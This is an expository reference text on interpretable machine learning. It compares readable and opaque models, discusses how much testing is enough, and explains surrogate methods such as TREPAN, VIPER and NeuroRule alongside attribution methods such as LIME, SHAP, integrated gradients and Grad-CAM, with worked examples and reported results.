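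The explainable boosting machine, an additive model developed at Microsoft, uses boosted trees to learn its curves. *Selecting Feature Interactions for Generalized Additive Models by Distilling Foundation Models* (2026) ranked models by accuracy across a public collection of regression datasets, where the task is to predict a number. The explainable boosting machine had the best average rank of the established interpretable models and finished ahead of XGBoost, a popular version of boosted trees. Some black-box models still did better. Average ranks don't show how large the differences were, because a difference of 0.1% counts as much as one of 10%.

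*XNNTab* (2025) compares readable models with black boxes on seven classification datasets. It uses macro F1, a score from 0 to 1 that is high when a model finds the members of every class with few false alarms. On five datasets, the better of logistic regression and a single decision tree came within about 0.04 of the best black box. On the other two, the gaps were 0.10 and 0.19. The gap can be much larger if a team tries the wrong readable model. On one dataset logistic regression scored 0.358, a decision tree 0.932 and XGBoost 0.974, so a team that tried only logistic regression would have concluded that it needed a black box. The paper's own network, which it classes as fully interpretable, reduced the 0.19 gap to 0.004, but it relies on features from a sparse autoencoder, and people may disagree about how readable those are.

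The drawback of an interpretable model may be longer training time instead of lower accuracy. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) compared sixteen interpretable methods on 216 tables and found that those designed to produce especially sparse models took significantly longer to train.

Rudin herself writes that very complicated networks dominate for images and text. She attributes this to a lack of randomness. The right label for a photograph containing a chair is always "chair", so there is less room for many equally good models. Medical images don't fit this explanation neatly. Their labels can be noisy, because radiologists can disagree about whether an X-ray shows pneumonia, but the input is still a grid of pixels, and a doctor would learn nothing from a curve for the brightness of one pixel.

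For images, Rudin proposes building an interpretable part into the network. In one design, the network learns typical parts of each class from the training images, such as the head or throat of a clay-coloured sparrow. It then scores how closely parts of a new image resemble them and adds up the scores. Rudin reports that these networks are about as accurate as the networks they were adapted from, and *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) treats them as evidence that good interpretable models exist for images too. The final sum is as easy to read as an additive model's. But ordinary network layers still compute each resemblance, so a person can see that the throat matched but not whether the match depended on its shape or on the lighting.

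Text resembles images in this respect, especially when the model has to write it, since nobody has found a short program that writes well.

Whether sensor data needs an opaque model largely depends on the stage of processing. No single point in a lidar scan identifies a cyclist, so finding one presents the same problem as it does in an image. Once the software has a table of objects with their positions and speeds, an interpretable model could decide when to brake. The comparisons above cover many kinds of tables but not driving software, so it is uncertain how well this would work in a car.

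### The case for relying on trials

*The Virtues of Interpretable Medical AI* (Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard, 2023) describes the opposing view and then criticises it. The philosopher Alex John London argued in 2019 that medicine has long accepted treatments nobody could explain. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century before anyone knew how it worked, and it is still uncertain why lithium stabilises mood. London thinks patients care more that a treatment works than that their doctor knows why. He argues that if a less accurate model misses more disease, a blanket preference for simple models is "a lethal prejudice". A citizens' jury study cited by Hatherley and colleagues gives him some support, since participants were less inclined to put interpretability ahead of accuracy in healthcare than elsewhere.

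Convincing explanations have also been dangerous in medicine. For decades, surgeons removed the whole breast and the muscle beneath it on the theory that this would stop cancer from returning, until trials found that less drastic surgery worked as well.

Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam made a similar argument in 2021. They demand "thorough and rigorous validation" in as many different populations as possible (quoted in Holm, 2023, *On the Justified Use of AI Decision Support in Evidence-Based Medicine*). They want evidence that patients do better and that marginalised groups are not worse off. They accept that explanations can help developers, but don't think a doctor should use them to justify trusting a particular output.

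Holm replies that trials can't provide all the information a patient needs. He borrows the example of an opaque system that recommends removing both of a patient's breasts. Her doctor can tell her that the system is usually right, but not why it recommends this operation over a milder one, so she can't weigh the reasons for the recommendation against what matters to her. Holm accepts that validation may be enough for decisions that don't require this kind of discussion.

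*Stop comparing spells* describes a case that is harder for Rudin's side to answer. One model predicts cardiac arrest from five familiar measurements and catches 75% of cases. The other catches 85%, but it uses hundreds of variables in combinations that nobody can fully interpret. The paper argues that such gaps often reflect too little investment in the interpretable model. That may be true, but a hospital that has to choose today can only choose among existing models.

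Hatherley and colleagues make the better reply that accuracy helps patients only if doctors act on it. If doctors acted on 90% of the readable model's correct warnings but only 75% of the opaque one's, the readable model would lead to treatment for 675 of the 1,000 patients and the opaque one for about 638. The opaque model would again lead to more patients being treated if doctors acted on more than about 79% of its correct warnings. A trial that measures patient outcomes, as Ghassemi and colleagues want, would show which model helps patients more. The reply is therefore an argument against choosing by accuracy alone, but not against relying on trials.

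However, the comparison with drugs is imperfect because X-ray images differ between hospitals, as the networks' drop in performance in Indiana showed, while an aspirin tablet is the same everywhere. A trial of such a network in one hospital is therefore weaker evidence of how it will perform in another than a drug trial would be.

### How much testing is enough

A test record with no failures can be used to calculate an upper bound on the failure rate. If each trial fails independently with probability *p*, the chance of *n* trials without a failure is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* that makes this chance 5%, since a higher rate would produce such a record less than one time in twenty. The solution is *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*), which is close to 3/*n* when *n* is large, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

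If a system completes 300 trials without a failure, its failure rate is probably below 1%. A hospital could collect that many cases of a common disease. But the Indiana test had only 39 pneumonia images, and even a network that caught all 39 might miss up to 7.4% of cases.

Fatal crashes are far rarer. To show that a car has fewer than one per 100 million miles, roughly the rate on American roads, a company needs about 300 million miles without a fatal crash, the value of *n* at which 3/*n* equals 1/100,000,000. A hundred cars driving day and night at an average of 25 mph would need nearly 14 years. One fatal crash along the way would raise the requirement to about 474 million miles.

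A safe car could also fail this test. If its true rate of fatal crashes were half the limit, it would have a 22% chance of completing 300 million miles without one. At a tenth of the limit, the chance would be 74%.

The result also applies only to the test conditions. If 1% of the miles were in fog, the company would have 3 million foggy miles, enough to show a rate below one fatal crash per million miles in fog, which is 100 times higher than the overall limit. And if engineers change the software halfway through, the earlier miles test the old version, so they count fully only if the change had no effect on safety.

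Companies can shorten the test by counting near misses or using simulations, but they must then assume that near misses predict deaths or that the simulation resembles the road. An explanation can also reduce the testing needed. Once Pomerleau knew that his network followed the grass beside the road, he could have tested it on bridges instead of driving thousands more miles past grassy verges.

### Which option suits which task

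An interpretable model is the natural starting point when the inputs are named measurements, the outcome is partly random and someone has to discuss or contest individual decisions. Predicting a patient's risk from blood tests is a typical case. The team should still train a good opaque model on the same data, as Rudin's milder rule implies, to learn how much accuracy it loses by using the interpretable one. If the difference is small enough to be due to chance, there is no gain in accuracy to justify the opaque model.

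If the gap is still large after serious work on the readable model, or if the inputs are pixels, lidar points or free text, the team probably needs an opaque model. Vidal and Ferry likewise see explanation as most important when a model can't be transparent by design. Explanations are most useful when someone has time to act on them, such as a radiologist with a difficult scan, an analyst with a flagged video or an engineer checking the model for shortcuts before release.

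Testing can provide most of the grounds for trusting an opaque model when failures are common enough to count and the conditions of use will stay close to those of the test. A network that screens for a common eye disease with one type of camera could meet both conditions. So could software that raises urgent alarms, when a doctor has no time to read an explanation. Testing is least sufficient for rare disasters, such as fatal crashes, and for opponents who adapt, as in most warfare. A team facing either problem can still narrow the task until tests cover it, for example by limiting a robotaxi to mapped streets in clear weather.

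## Replacing the network with rules or a decision tree

When a team does need an opaque model, it can train a small, readable surrogate to imitate that model. LIME builds a surrogate that imitates the model only on inputs similar to a single case (see "Scoring the inputs behind one decision"). A surrogate for a whole network is usually a set of if-then rules or a decision tree, a branching series of yes/no questions that ends in an answer.

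### How to build and check a surrogate

Suppose that a hospital has a network that decides which patients on a ward need an urgent review. An engineer can imitate it with a tree in five steps:

1. She collects a few thousand patient records, or generates artificial ones, and sets some aside for testing.
2. She runs every record through the network and notes its output, "review" or "no review". She ignores what actually happened to the patients, because she wants to copy the network, mistakes included.
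3. She runs a standard program that finds the question that best separates the two outputs, such as "Is blood oxygen below 90%?". The program repeats the search within each branch until the tree reaches a size limit.
4. She measures the tree's fidelity on the records she set aside and counts its questions.
5. She looks at the cases in which the tree and the network disagree, and checks what they have in common.

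The last step is needed even when fidelity is high, because a tree that usually agrees with the network can still be clearly more or less accurate. Suppose that the network is right in 90 of 100 test cases and the tree agrees with it in 95. Since there are only two possible outputs, exactly one of the models is right in each of the five remaining cases. The tree is therefore right in 85 cases if the network is right in all five, and in 95 if the tree is.

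The five cases where the tree and the network disagree may be the dangerous ones. For example, the network may have learned to recognise sepsis in patients without a fever, while the tree flags sepsis only if there is a fever. If five of the 100 patients have sepsis and no fever, the tree misses all of them and still has a fidelity of 95%. A doctor who reads the tree would wrongly conclude that the network misses them too.

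*REASONX* (State, Ruggieri and Turini, 2026) attaches a separate fidelity to each leaf (end point) of the tree. For example, 90 of the 100 cases might end at a leaf where the models agree 89 times, and the other ten at a leaf where they agree six times. The overall fidelity is still 95%, but a doctor whose patient ends up at the second leaf can see that the tree is unreliable there. This partly answers Rudin's objection that users can't tell which explanations are wrong.

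### TREPAN

*Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks*, by Craven and Shavlik, introduced an early version of this procedure, called TREPAN, in the mid-1990s. Ordinary tree-building programs run short of data because every question divides the remaining cases. After four levels of questions, 303 patients are spread over 16 branches, about 19 in each. TREPAN can create as many new cases as it needs and use the network to label them. For example, before it chooses the next question for patients over 60 with low oxygen, it adds artificial patients who fit that description until it has at least 1,000 cases. It draws each value separately from the range seen in the training data, so some artificial patients may have combinations of values that no real patient has.

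TREPAN next expands the branch with the largest possible gain in fidelity, which it estimates as (share of cases that reach the branch) × (1 − fidelity there). A branch that 40% of cases reach, with a fidelity of 0.95, scores 0.02. One that 10% reach, with a fidelity of 0.6, scores 0.04, so TREPAN expands it first. The questions can take the form "Are at least two of these three things true?", which keeps the tree small. Growth stops when all cases in each remaining branch almost certainly get the same output, or when the tree has 15 questions.

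Craven and Shavlik tested TREPAN on four tasks and compared its trees with those from C4.5, a standard program that learned from the true answers instead of the network's outputs.

| Task | Network accuracy | TREPAN accuracy | C4.5 accuracy | TREPAN fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 84.5% | 81.8% | 71.0% | 94.1% |
| Promoters (DNA) | 90.6% | 87.6% | 84.4% | 85.7% |
| Protein-coding DNA | 94.1% | 91.4% | 90.3% | 92.4% |
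| Votes in Congress | 92.2% | 90.8% | 89.2% | 95.9% |

The heart disease data cover 303 patients, so the tree and the network disagreed about roughly 18 of them, and the network was right about eight more patients than the tree. If the only possible answers were disease and no disease, the network must have been right in about 13 of the disagreements and the tree in about five.

In the promoter task, the accuracies of the tree and the network differed by only three points, but their outputs differed for one DNA sequence in seven. Comparing only the accuracies would have made the tree seem a much closer copy of the network than it was. The networks were also small by current standards, with at most 40 hidden units.

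### VIPER and trees that control something

A network that drives is harder to imitate, because each action affects what happens next. If a tree steers slightly wrong, the car reaches a position the network would never have reached, and the recorded drives contain no example of what to do there. *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction* (Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama, 2018) presents a method called VIPER that collects these missing examples. VIPER first records what the network does and fits a tree to it. Then it puts the tree in control, records what the network would have done in each situation that arises, adds these examples to the data and fits a new tree. After several rounds it keeps the best tree.

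VIPER also gives more weight to situations in which a mistake would lose more reward. The weight is the network's estimate of the total reward if it continues as usual, minus its estimate if it takes the worst available action now. On an empty road, these might be 100 and 98, a weight of 2. With a pedestrian ahead, they might be 100 and 0, a weight of 100, so an example with the pedestrian would appear in the training sample 50 times as often. Bastani and colleagues prove that fidelity alone can be badly misleading. In a game they constructed, one policy copies the network at nearly every step but makes one fatal mistake and earns nothing, while another disagrees with the network at a large share of steps and earns almost the full reward.

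The resulting trees had fewer than 1,000 nodes (questions and answers combined) and played three simple games perfectly, including Atari's Pong. They were about a tenth of the size of trees from DAGGER, an earlier method that treats all mistakes as equal. The team could also prove facts about how the trees behave. In a simplified Pong, where the player has to keep a ball from hitting the bottom of the screen, a tree never loses if a ball starting in the upper half always comes back up within 40 time steps. Because each leaf of the tree fixes one action and the ball moves in straight lines, this condition can be written as a long list of linear inequalities, which standard software can check for every possible start. The software found a case in which the tree lost, and the team removed it by making the paddle slightly longer.

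Such a proof would be valuable for a car or a weapon, but it applies only to the tree, so a developer who wants the guarantee has to use the tree instead of the network to control the system.

VIPER's trees are easier for software to check than for people to read. *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes that one can always trace how such a tree chose an action, but that people can't work through a deep tree themselves. In a balanced tree with 1,000 nodes, following one decision means reading about nine questions, while getting an overview of the whole policy means reading about 500. The trees may be larger than necessary, since *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (2023) reports that VIPER does not achieve the best possible balance of size and performance.

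### NeuroRule and rule sets that evolve

TREPAN and VIPER build a tree one question at a time. *NeuroRule* (Kodavanti, Shahrzad and Miikkulainen, 2026) instead improves whole sets of rules by trial and error. A rule might be "if age is over 60 and cholesterol is over 240, then heart disease". A condition can compare a variable with a fixed number or with another variable. Each rule that applies to a patient adds its own number of points to one diagnosis, and the rule set chooses the diagnosis with the most points. If no rule applies, it gives a default answer, usually the most common one.

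The program keeps 100 rule sets and runs for 200 generations. In each generation it scores the rule sets, selects good ones and combines parts of them, for example by joining the first rules of one set to the last rules of another. It also makes random changes, such as shifting a threshold or deleting a condition. It discards changes that produce a contradiction, such as "under 20 and over 30".

NeuroRule searches for rule sets that match the network's output in as many cases as possible and use as few conditions as possible. It favours sets that no other set beats on both counts. For example, a set with 93% agreement and three conditions would do well, and so would one with 95% agreement and twelve conditions. A set with 92% agreement and five conditions would not, because the first set is both shorter and closer to the network.

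Kodavanti and colleagues tested the method on three public medical datasets, covering breast cancer, heart disease and diabetes. They trained each network only on patients whose measurements all fell in the middle of the range, then tested it on similar patients and on patients with extreme values. They also tried the method without the original data. In that version, they generated random patients within the known range of each variable and recorded the network's answers. These are the accuracies when the middle group made up 80% of the data, averaged over ten runs:

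| Test patients | Network | Rules | Rules with few conditions | Rules without original data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer, typical | 1.000 | 0.947 | 0.947 | 0.927 |
| Breast cancer, extreme | 0.759 | 0.909 | 0.925 | 0.867 |
| Heart disease, typical | 0.888 | 0.900 | 0.893 | 0.835 |
| Heart disease, extreme | 0.777 | 0.829 | 0.848 | 0.800 |
| Diabetes, typical | 0.749 | 0.720 | 0.724 | 0.691 |
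| Diabetes, extreme | 0.692 | 0.700 | 0.698 | 0.700 |

The second objective made the rules much shorter with almost no loss of accuracy. The average number of conditions fell from 39 to 1.5 for breast cancer, from 132 to 7 for heart disease and from 103 to 6 for diabetes. Without the original data, the rules were usually less accurate. Kodavanti and colleagues think this is because random patients often have combinations of values that the network never learned to handle, and the rules copy its mistakes on those patients. If so, the lower accuracy doesn't make the rules a worse description of the network.

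These figures measure the rules' accuracy in diagnosing patients, not their fidelity, which is how often they matched the network. Accuracy gives the fidelity only where the network made no mistakes, as with typical breast cancer patients, for whom the fidelity was therefore 94.7%. For breast cancer patients with extreme values, the rules were 15 percentage points more accurate than the network, so the two must have disagreed in at least 15% of cases. For typical diabetes patients, accuracies of 0.749 and 0.720 are compatible with any fidelity from 47% to 97%.

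A hospital might welcome rules that are more accurate than the network, but such rules can't be a faithful account of what the network does. *Am I Building a White Box Agent or Interpreting a Black Box* separates these two aims. Accuracy is what counts if a team uses the network to derive rules and then discards it, but fidelity counts more if the network stays in use and the rules are supposed to explain it.

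NeuroRule is more convincing as a way to get accurate rules, though even that may not require the network. Kodavanti and colleagues also evolved short rules directly from the true diagnoses. For typical patients in the same test, these rules scored 0.953, 0.887 and 0.727, about the same as the rules that copied the network. Rudin would presumably conclude that the hospital should have started with rules.

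The networks were also tiny, with layers of 32, 16 and 2 units. The breast cancer data has 30 inputs, so the network trained on it had (30 × 32 + 32) + (32 × 16 + 16) + (16 × 2 + 2) = 1,554 parameters. A vision transformer with about 300 million parameters is some 200,000 times larger. The results therefore don't show that anyone could condense a network that reads X-rays into seven conditions.

### Rules that follow the network's layers

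NeuroRule and TREPAN look only at a network's inputs and outputs. Trieu and Son (2026), in *xDNN(ASP)*, also use the activations in between. Their system starts at the output and works backwards, writing rules that connect each layer to the one before it. Their small example is the same task as the car's warning flag. The network has hidden layers of four and two units, and the system extracted rules that amount to this:

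- The output is 0 if a certain unit in the second hidden layer, call it P, is at most −0.37.
- P is at most −0.37 if a certain unit in the first hidden layer, call it Q, is at most 0.22 or above 0.75.
- Q is at most 0.22 if both inputs are 0, and above 0.75 if both are 1.

In the car, this would mean that the flag stays down when the sensors agree, which is correct for all four inputs. But the network can't compute P the way the rule describes. Q affects P through a single fixed weight, so raising Q either always pushes P up or always pushes it down. Q alone therefore can't make P low at both ends of Q's range and higher in the middle. Other units in the first layer must also contribute to P, and the rules omit them. Rules can match a network's outputs perfectly and still misdescribe its calculation, even when they refer to the network's own units.

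Trieu and Son tested the system on two artificial datasets with ten input variables each. In the first, two variables determined the answer, and the best rules were right in 94% of cases and the network in 96.3%. In the second, three variables did, and the figures were 83.4% and 91.9%. Ordinary decision trees trained on the same data were right in 84.4% on the first dataset and 52.3% on the second, so the rules captured something the trees missed. The rules also indicated that few of the 128 hidden units in one network mattered, and a new network with only ten was just as accurate.

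Trieu and Son measure fidelity by comparing the overall accuracy of the rules with that of the network, rather than comparing their answers case by case. Two models that are each right in 90 of 100 cases would get a perfect score even if they made entirely different mistakes and agreed in only 80. Trieu and Son also acknowledge that the rules may be hard to read, because their number grows in proportion to the size of the network. If a network produced one rule for every 1,000 parameters, ViT-Large would produce 307,000 rules.

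### Why readable rules don't work on pixels

All these methods need variables that mean something on their own, such as age or the position of a ball, but single pixels have no such meaning. Combining a few pixels in one rule doesn't help. In an image of 224 by 224 pixels, a cyclist who fits in a 20-by-20 square can appear in 42,025 positions, each involving a different set of pixels. The rules would have to cover every position, as well as different sizes, angles and lighting.

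The experiments avoided this problem. VIPER's Pong tree received positions and speeds as numbers instead of the picture on the screen. NeuroRule's breast cancer data came from images of cells, but someone had already converted each image into named measurements. Kodavanti and colleagues leave image networks to future work, as do Trieu and Son.

In a self-driving car, a decision tree could imitate the planning stage, which works with named objects, but not the perception stage. Researchers need variables for concepts such as "wheel" or "crosswalk" before they can write rules about images (see "Expressing decisions in human concepts").

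### Exact conversion and its cost

Engineers can replace one type of opaque model, the random forest, with a single decision tree that always gives the same answer. A random forest consists of many decision trees, often hundreds, which is too many for anyone to follow at once. Its output is the answer that most of them give. The trees contain a limited number of questions, so together they divide all possible inputs into a limited number of regions, each with a single answer. One large tree can reproduce those regions exactly.

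The simplest way to merge the trees into one is to attach a copy of the second tree to every leaf of the first, then a copy of the third to every leaf of the result, and so on. *On Computing Optimal Tree Ensembles* (2023) shows that if there are ℓ trees with at most *s* questions each, the single tree needs no more than (*s* + 1)^ℓ − 1 questions. Three trees with one question each need at most seven questions, while ten trees with seven questions each may need up to 8^10 − 1, or about 1.07 billion. The paper also proves that a forest can be exponentially smaller than any single tree that does the same job, so the growth is sometimes unavoidable.

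*Born-Again Tree Ensembles* (2020) presents an algorithm that finds the smallest single tree with exactly the same outputs as a given forest. On six datasets, trimming this tree made it much simpler without worsening its predictions, although a trimmed tree may no longer match the forest on every input. The paper calls for faster algorithms to handle larger datasets. Vidal and Ferry note that many such problems are NP-hard, which means no known method solves every case quickly. Even an ideal algorithm couldn't make every forest readable, because the complexity gap theorem applies to forests too.

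### Why matching outputs is not enough

A surrogate can match a model's answers while using different variables. *Interpreting Random Forests* (Mairhöfer, Krause and colleagues, 2026) compared 12 ways of explaining a forest, and checked whether each surrogate gave similar predictions to the forest and whether it relied on the same variables. The results on these two measures often differed, and no method was best at everything. In two of the simulations, the method that picks the most typical tree in the forest best reproduced the forest's choice of variables but had the least similar predictions. In simulations where the variables had straight-line effects, a linear model reproduced the predictions well but used a noticeably different set of variables.

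Biloš, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Study of Tabular Foundation Models*, propose a stricter standard. They studied large networks that receive a table of labelled examples, such as past patients with known diagnoses, and predict the label of a new row without further training. The team calls a simple rule a faithful surrogate for such a network if it passes four tests:

1. Its probabilities closely follow the network's, with a correlation of at least 0.85.
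2. Its accuracy is within three percentage points of the network's.
3. It usually chooses the same answer, with a Cohen's kappa of at least 0.8. Kappa is (agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance).
4. It still holds when researchers intervene in the network and preserve only the components that the rule names.

The fog rule from the car example shows why the last test is necessary. It agreed with the network in 98 of 100 moments, and each raised the flag ten times. Two models that each flag ten moments at random would agree in 82% of cases on average, so kappa is (0.98 − 0.82) / 0.18 = 0.89. The correlation is also 0.89, and the accuracies can't differ by more than two percentage points. The fog rule passes all three tests of outputs, although the network receives no information about fog. It fails the last test because if, on a clear day, an engineer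 feeds the network the sensor signals from a foggy moment, the network still raises the flag.

Biloš and colleagues found that a weighted vote worked well as a surrogate for a network called TabPFNv2. At its ninth layer, the network gives each labelled row a weight, and adding up the weights for each label approximately reproduces its prediction. When they made the weights equal, accuracy fell from 0.87 to 0.49, no better than always choosing the most common label. A second network, TabICLv2, was about as accurate, but its predictions matched a different rule, which averages the rows with each label and picks the label whose average is closest to the new row. Applying either network's rule to the other cut accuracy by 33 to 40 points. The vote passed all the tests on 40 of 49 datasets, and the averaging rule passed them all on 43. For a third network, Mitra, the best-matching rule missed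 the accuracy test by 1.5 points.

The cut-offs are conventional, but moving two of them slightly changed the counts by only a few datasets. Equalising the weights shows that TabPFNv2 needs them, but doesn't rule out other factors. The vote also matched less well when there were many possible labels. Biloš and colleagues describe the rules as accounts of the networks' behaviour rather than of their internal computation, but they could still use the rules to predict new failures. For example, because TabPFNv2 behaves as if similar rows vote, they expected that changing the labels of the rows with the most weight would corrupt its predictions, and it did.

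A rule like this explains less to a doctor than seven conditions about age and cholesterol would. It could show her the few past patients who most influenced a prediction, but not which of their symptoms made the network treat them as similar to her own patient.

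## Scoring the inputs behind one decision

A doctor who wants to know which symptoms influenced a prediction needs *attributions*, which are scores for how much each input variable contributed to one output. For an image, each pixel or region gets a score, and software usually displays the scores as a heat map. The best-known methods are LIME, SHAP, integrated gradients and Grad-CAM. The first two only require running the model, while the other two also require access to its internal calculations.

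### LIME

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, describe how LIME builds its local surrogate for a text or an image:

1. Divide the input into parts that people recognise, such as words or patches of similar pixels.
2. Make many copies, each with a random selection of parts removed. For an image, this means greying out patches.
3. Run the model on every copy *z* and record its output *f*(*z*).
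4. Give each copy the weight π(*z*) = e^(−*D*²/σ²), where *D* is its distance from the original and σ sets how quickly the weight falls.
5. Choose a few parts, such as ten, and find the weighted sum *g* of those parts that minimises Σ π(*z*) × (*f*(*z*) − *g*(*z*))². The multipliers in *g* are the scores.

Ribeiro and colleagues applied LIME to a model that sorted online posts into "Christianity" and "atheism" with 94% accuracy. For one post, the highest-scoring words included "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with religion. The team then found that "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and that 99% of those examples were about atheism. The model had learned a shortcut, much as the X-ray networks learned to recognise the hospital.

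The weighted sum may imitate the model poorly, even for inputs close to the case being explained. In *Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision Trees*, Bouyahia and Kalogeratos (2026) explained a neural network with four hidden layers on eight datasets and used R² to measure how well the surrogate fit the network. An R² of 1 means the surrogate exactly reproduces the network's outputs on the altered copies, and 0 means it does no better than always giving their average.

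| Dataset | Fit of weighted sum | Fit of decision tree |
|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 0.53 | 0.69 |
| Iris flowers | 0.55 | 0.78 |
| Wine | 0.32 | 0.40 |
| Handwritten digits | 0.24 | 0.44 |
| Forest cover | 0.36 | 0.56 |
| California house prices | 0.30 | 0.89 |
| Diabetes | 0.89 | 0.56 |
| Ames house prices | 0.87 | 0.51 |

The tree fitted better than the weighted sum on six datasets and worse on two, so an engineer has to measure the fit for each task. Repeating the procedure wouldn't have exposed the bad fits. On the digits, the weighted sum gave nearly the same scores in every run (an average similarity of 0.98 out of 1), although its fit was only 0.24. A third surrogate, a decision tree with softened questions, fitted best on seven datasets, but its scores for the digits varied more between runs.

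### Integrated gradients

A *gradient* measures how fast a model's output changes when an input changes slightly. It is quick to compute but can miss an important input. Suppose a model's output rises from 0 to 1 as a blood marker rises from 0 to 1, then stays at 1 at higher marker levels. For a patient with a marker level of 2, the gradient is 0, even though the marker is the only reason the output is 1.

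Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, solve this by averaging the slope over a path from a *baseline*, an input that stands for the absence of any signal. The score of input *i* is

(*xᵢ* − *bᵢ*) × average over α from 0 to 1 of ∂*f*/∂*xᵢ* at the point *b* + α(*x* − *b*)

where *x* is the actual input and *b* is the baseline. In practice, an engineer does the following:

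1. Choose a baseline, such as a black image.
2. Create 20 to 300 evenly spaced steps between the baseline and the actual input.
3. Compute the gradient at each step and average the results.
4. Multiply each average by the difference between the input and the baseline.
5. Check that the scores add up to the difference between the two outputs, and use more steps if they don't.

With a baseline of 0, the slope for the blood marker is 1 on the first half of the path and 0 on the second. The average slope is 0.5, and multiplying it by the distance of 2 gives a score of 1, which equals the whole change in the output.

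Sundararajan and colleagues used the method on a network that grades eye disease from photographs of the retina. The scores concentrated on a few lesions, positive around the edges and negative inside, which suggests that the network responds to a lesion's boundary. In a chemistry network, atoms with different neighbours received identical scores. The team traced this to the network's design, which didn't fully combine information about atoms with information about their bonds.

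The baseline affects what the scores can reveal. With a black baseline, a black pixel always scores 0, because it doesn't differ from the baseline. Air looks dark on an X-ray, so a map for a collapsed lung could score the pocket of air near 0, even if the network relied on it.

### Grad-CAM

Grad-CAM scores regions instead of single pixels. It works on convolutional networks, which slide small pattern detectors across an image. Each detector *k* produces a map *A^k* of activations that records where its pattern appears. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, compute the heat map for one answer, such as "cat", in three steps:

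1. For each map in the last convolutional layer, compute how fast the network's score for "cat" changes with the activation at each position.
2. Average these slopes over all positions to get one weight, *w_k*, for the map.
3. At each position, compute max(0, Σ *w_k* × *A^k*).

Suppose at one position a fur detector has a weight of 0.5 and an activation of 2, and a wheel detector has a weight of −0.3 and an activation of 1. The heat there is 0.5 × 2 − 0.3 × 1 = 0.7. Where only the wheel detector is active, the sum is negative and Grad-CAM replaces it with zero, so the map never shows evidence against the answer.

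The maps are coarse. Selvaraju and colleagues give a size of 14 by 14 for typical networks, so an image 224 pixels square gets one number for each block of 16 by 16 pixels. Software then enlarges the map smoothly, which can make its outline look more precise than it is. For finer detail, the team multiplied the map by the output of Guided Backprop, a method that traces gradients back to the pixels but discards negative values along the way.

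### SHAP

Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, base SHAP on the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a payoff among players who earned it together. If there are *M* input variables, the score of variable *i* is

φ*ᵢ* = Σ [|*S*|! (*M* − |*S*| − 1)! / *M*!] × [*f*(*S* with *i*) − *f*(*S*)]

The sum covers every set *S* of the other variables, |*S*| is the number of variables in the set, and *f*(*S*) is the model's expected output when only those variables are known. The calculation is easier to follow as steps:

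1. Start with the output when no variable is known.
2. Add the variables one at a time and record how much each changes the output.
3. Repeat this for every possible order and average each variable's changes.

Suppose one car brakes only if its camera and radar both detect an obstacle, while another brakes if either does. Both sensors read 1, meaning they detect an obstacle, and an unknown sensor counts as 0. In the first car, adding the camera first leaves the output at 0, and adding the radar then changes it to 1, so the radar gets the credit. In the opposite order, the camera gets the credit, so each sensor averages 0.5. In the second car, whichever sensor is added first gets the credit, so each again averages 0.5. The table also includes the network from the start of this reference, which raises a flag if exactly one sensor detects something.

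| Rule | Output now | Camera's score | Radar's score | Output with camera off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both detect | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Either detects | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Exactly one detects | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The first two cars have identical scores, but switching off the camera stops only the first from braking. In the third row, both sensors score 0, yet switching off either one changes the answer, so a score of 0 doesn't mean that an input doesn't matter.

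Lundberg and Lee prove that, among methods that explain an output as a sum of scores, only Shapley values satisfy three conditions. First, the scores and the starting value add up to the model's output. Second, a missing input scores 0. Third, if a model changes so that an input's contribution stays the same or grows in every combination, that input's score doesn't fall. LIME's usual weights don't guarantee the first and third conditions, but Lundberg and Lee derive weights that make the same kind of fitting produce Shapley values. This version, Kernel SHAP, saves time because it doesn't go through every possible order of the inputs, and ten inputs already have 3.6 million.

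Most models can't run with a variable missing, so the software substitutes values from other records, usually assuming that the variables are independent. It might then combine a five-year-old's age with an adult's weight, and the model's output for this impossible patient would affect the real patient's scores.

Even methods with strong mathematical foundations can score the same inputs differently. Suppose a car brakes with a force equal to the weaker of two signals, and the signals are 1 and 3. With a baseline of zero, integrated gradients gives the weaker signal a score of 1 and the stronger one 0, but Shapley values give each 0.5. Sundararajan and colleagues use an abstract version of this example and call the choice between the two results "somewhat subjective".

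### Scores that can be no better than guessing

The two braking rules are an example of a wider problem. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) studies methods that are both complete and linear, such as SHAP and integrated gradients. A method is *complete* if its scores add up to the difference between the model's output and its average output on the baseline. It is *linear* if, whenever a model adds together a separate function of each variable, each variable's score depends only on its own function.

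Suppose that a doctor uses the scores to decide whether a small rise in blood pressure would raise or lower a patient's predicted risk. The theorem says that, for any rule she applies to the scores,

(worst-case success when the risk rises) + (worst-case success when it falls) ≤ 1

Tossing a coin also gives 0.5 + 0.5 = 1, and always answering "rises" gives 1 + 0. The theorem needs two assumptions:

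- The variable can take a continuous range of values around the patient's own, and the baseline includes values outside the range she is asking about. (The authors say a proof for variables with more than a few separate values would be similar. The on/off sensors have too few.)
- The type of model is flexible enough to combine any behaviour inside that range with different straight-line pieces outside it. Neural networks of reasonable size usually are.

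The proof works because the scores also depend on how the model behaves on inputs very different from the patient's. Bilodeau and colleagues take one model in which the predicted risk rises as an input increases near the patient's value, and another in which it falls. They then change how both models behave far from that value until the scores match, so a doctor can't use the scores to tell the models apart.

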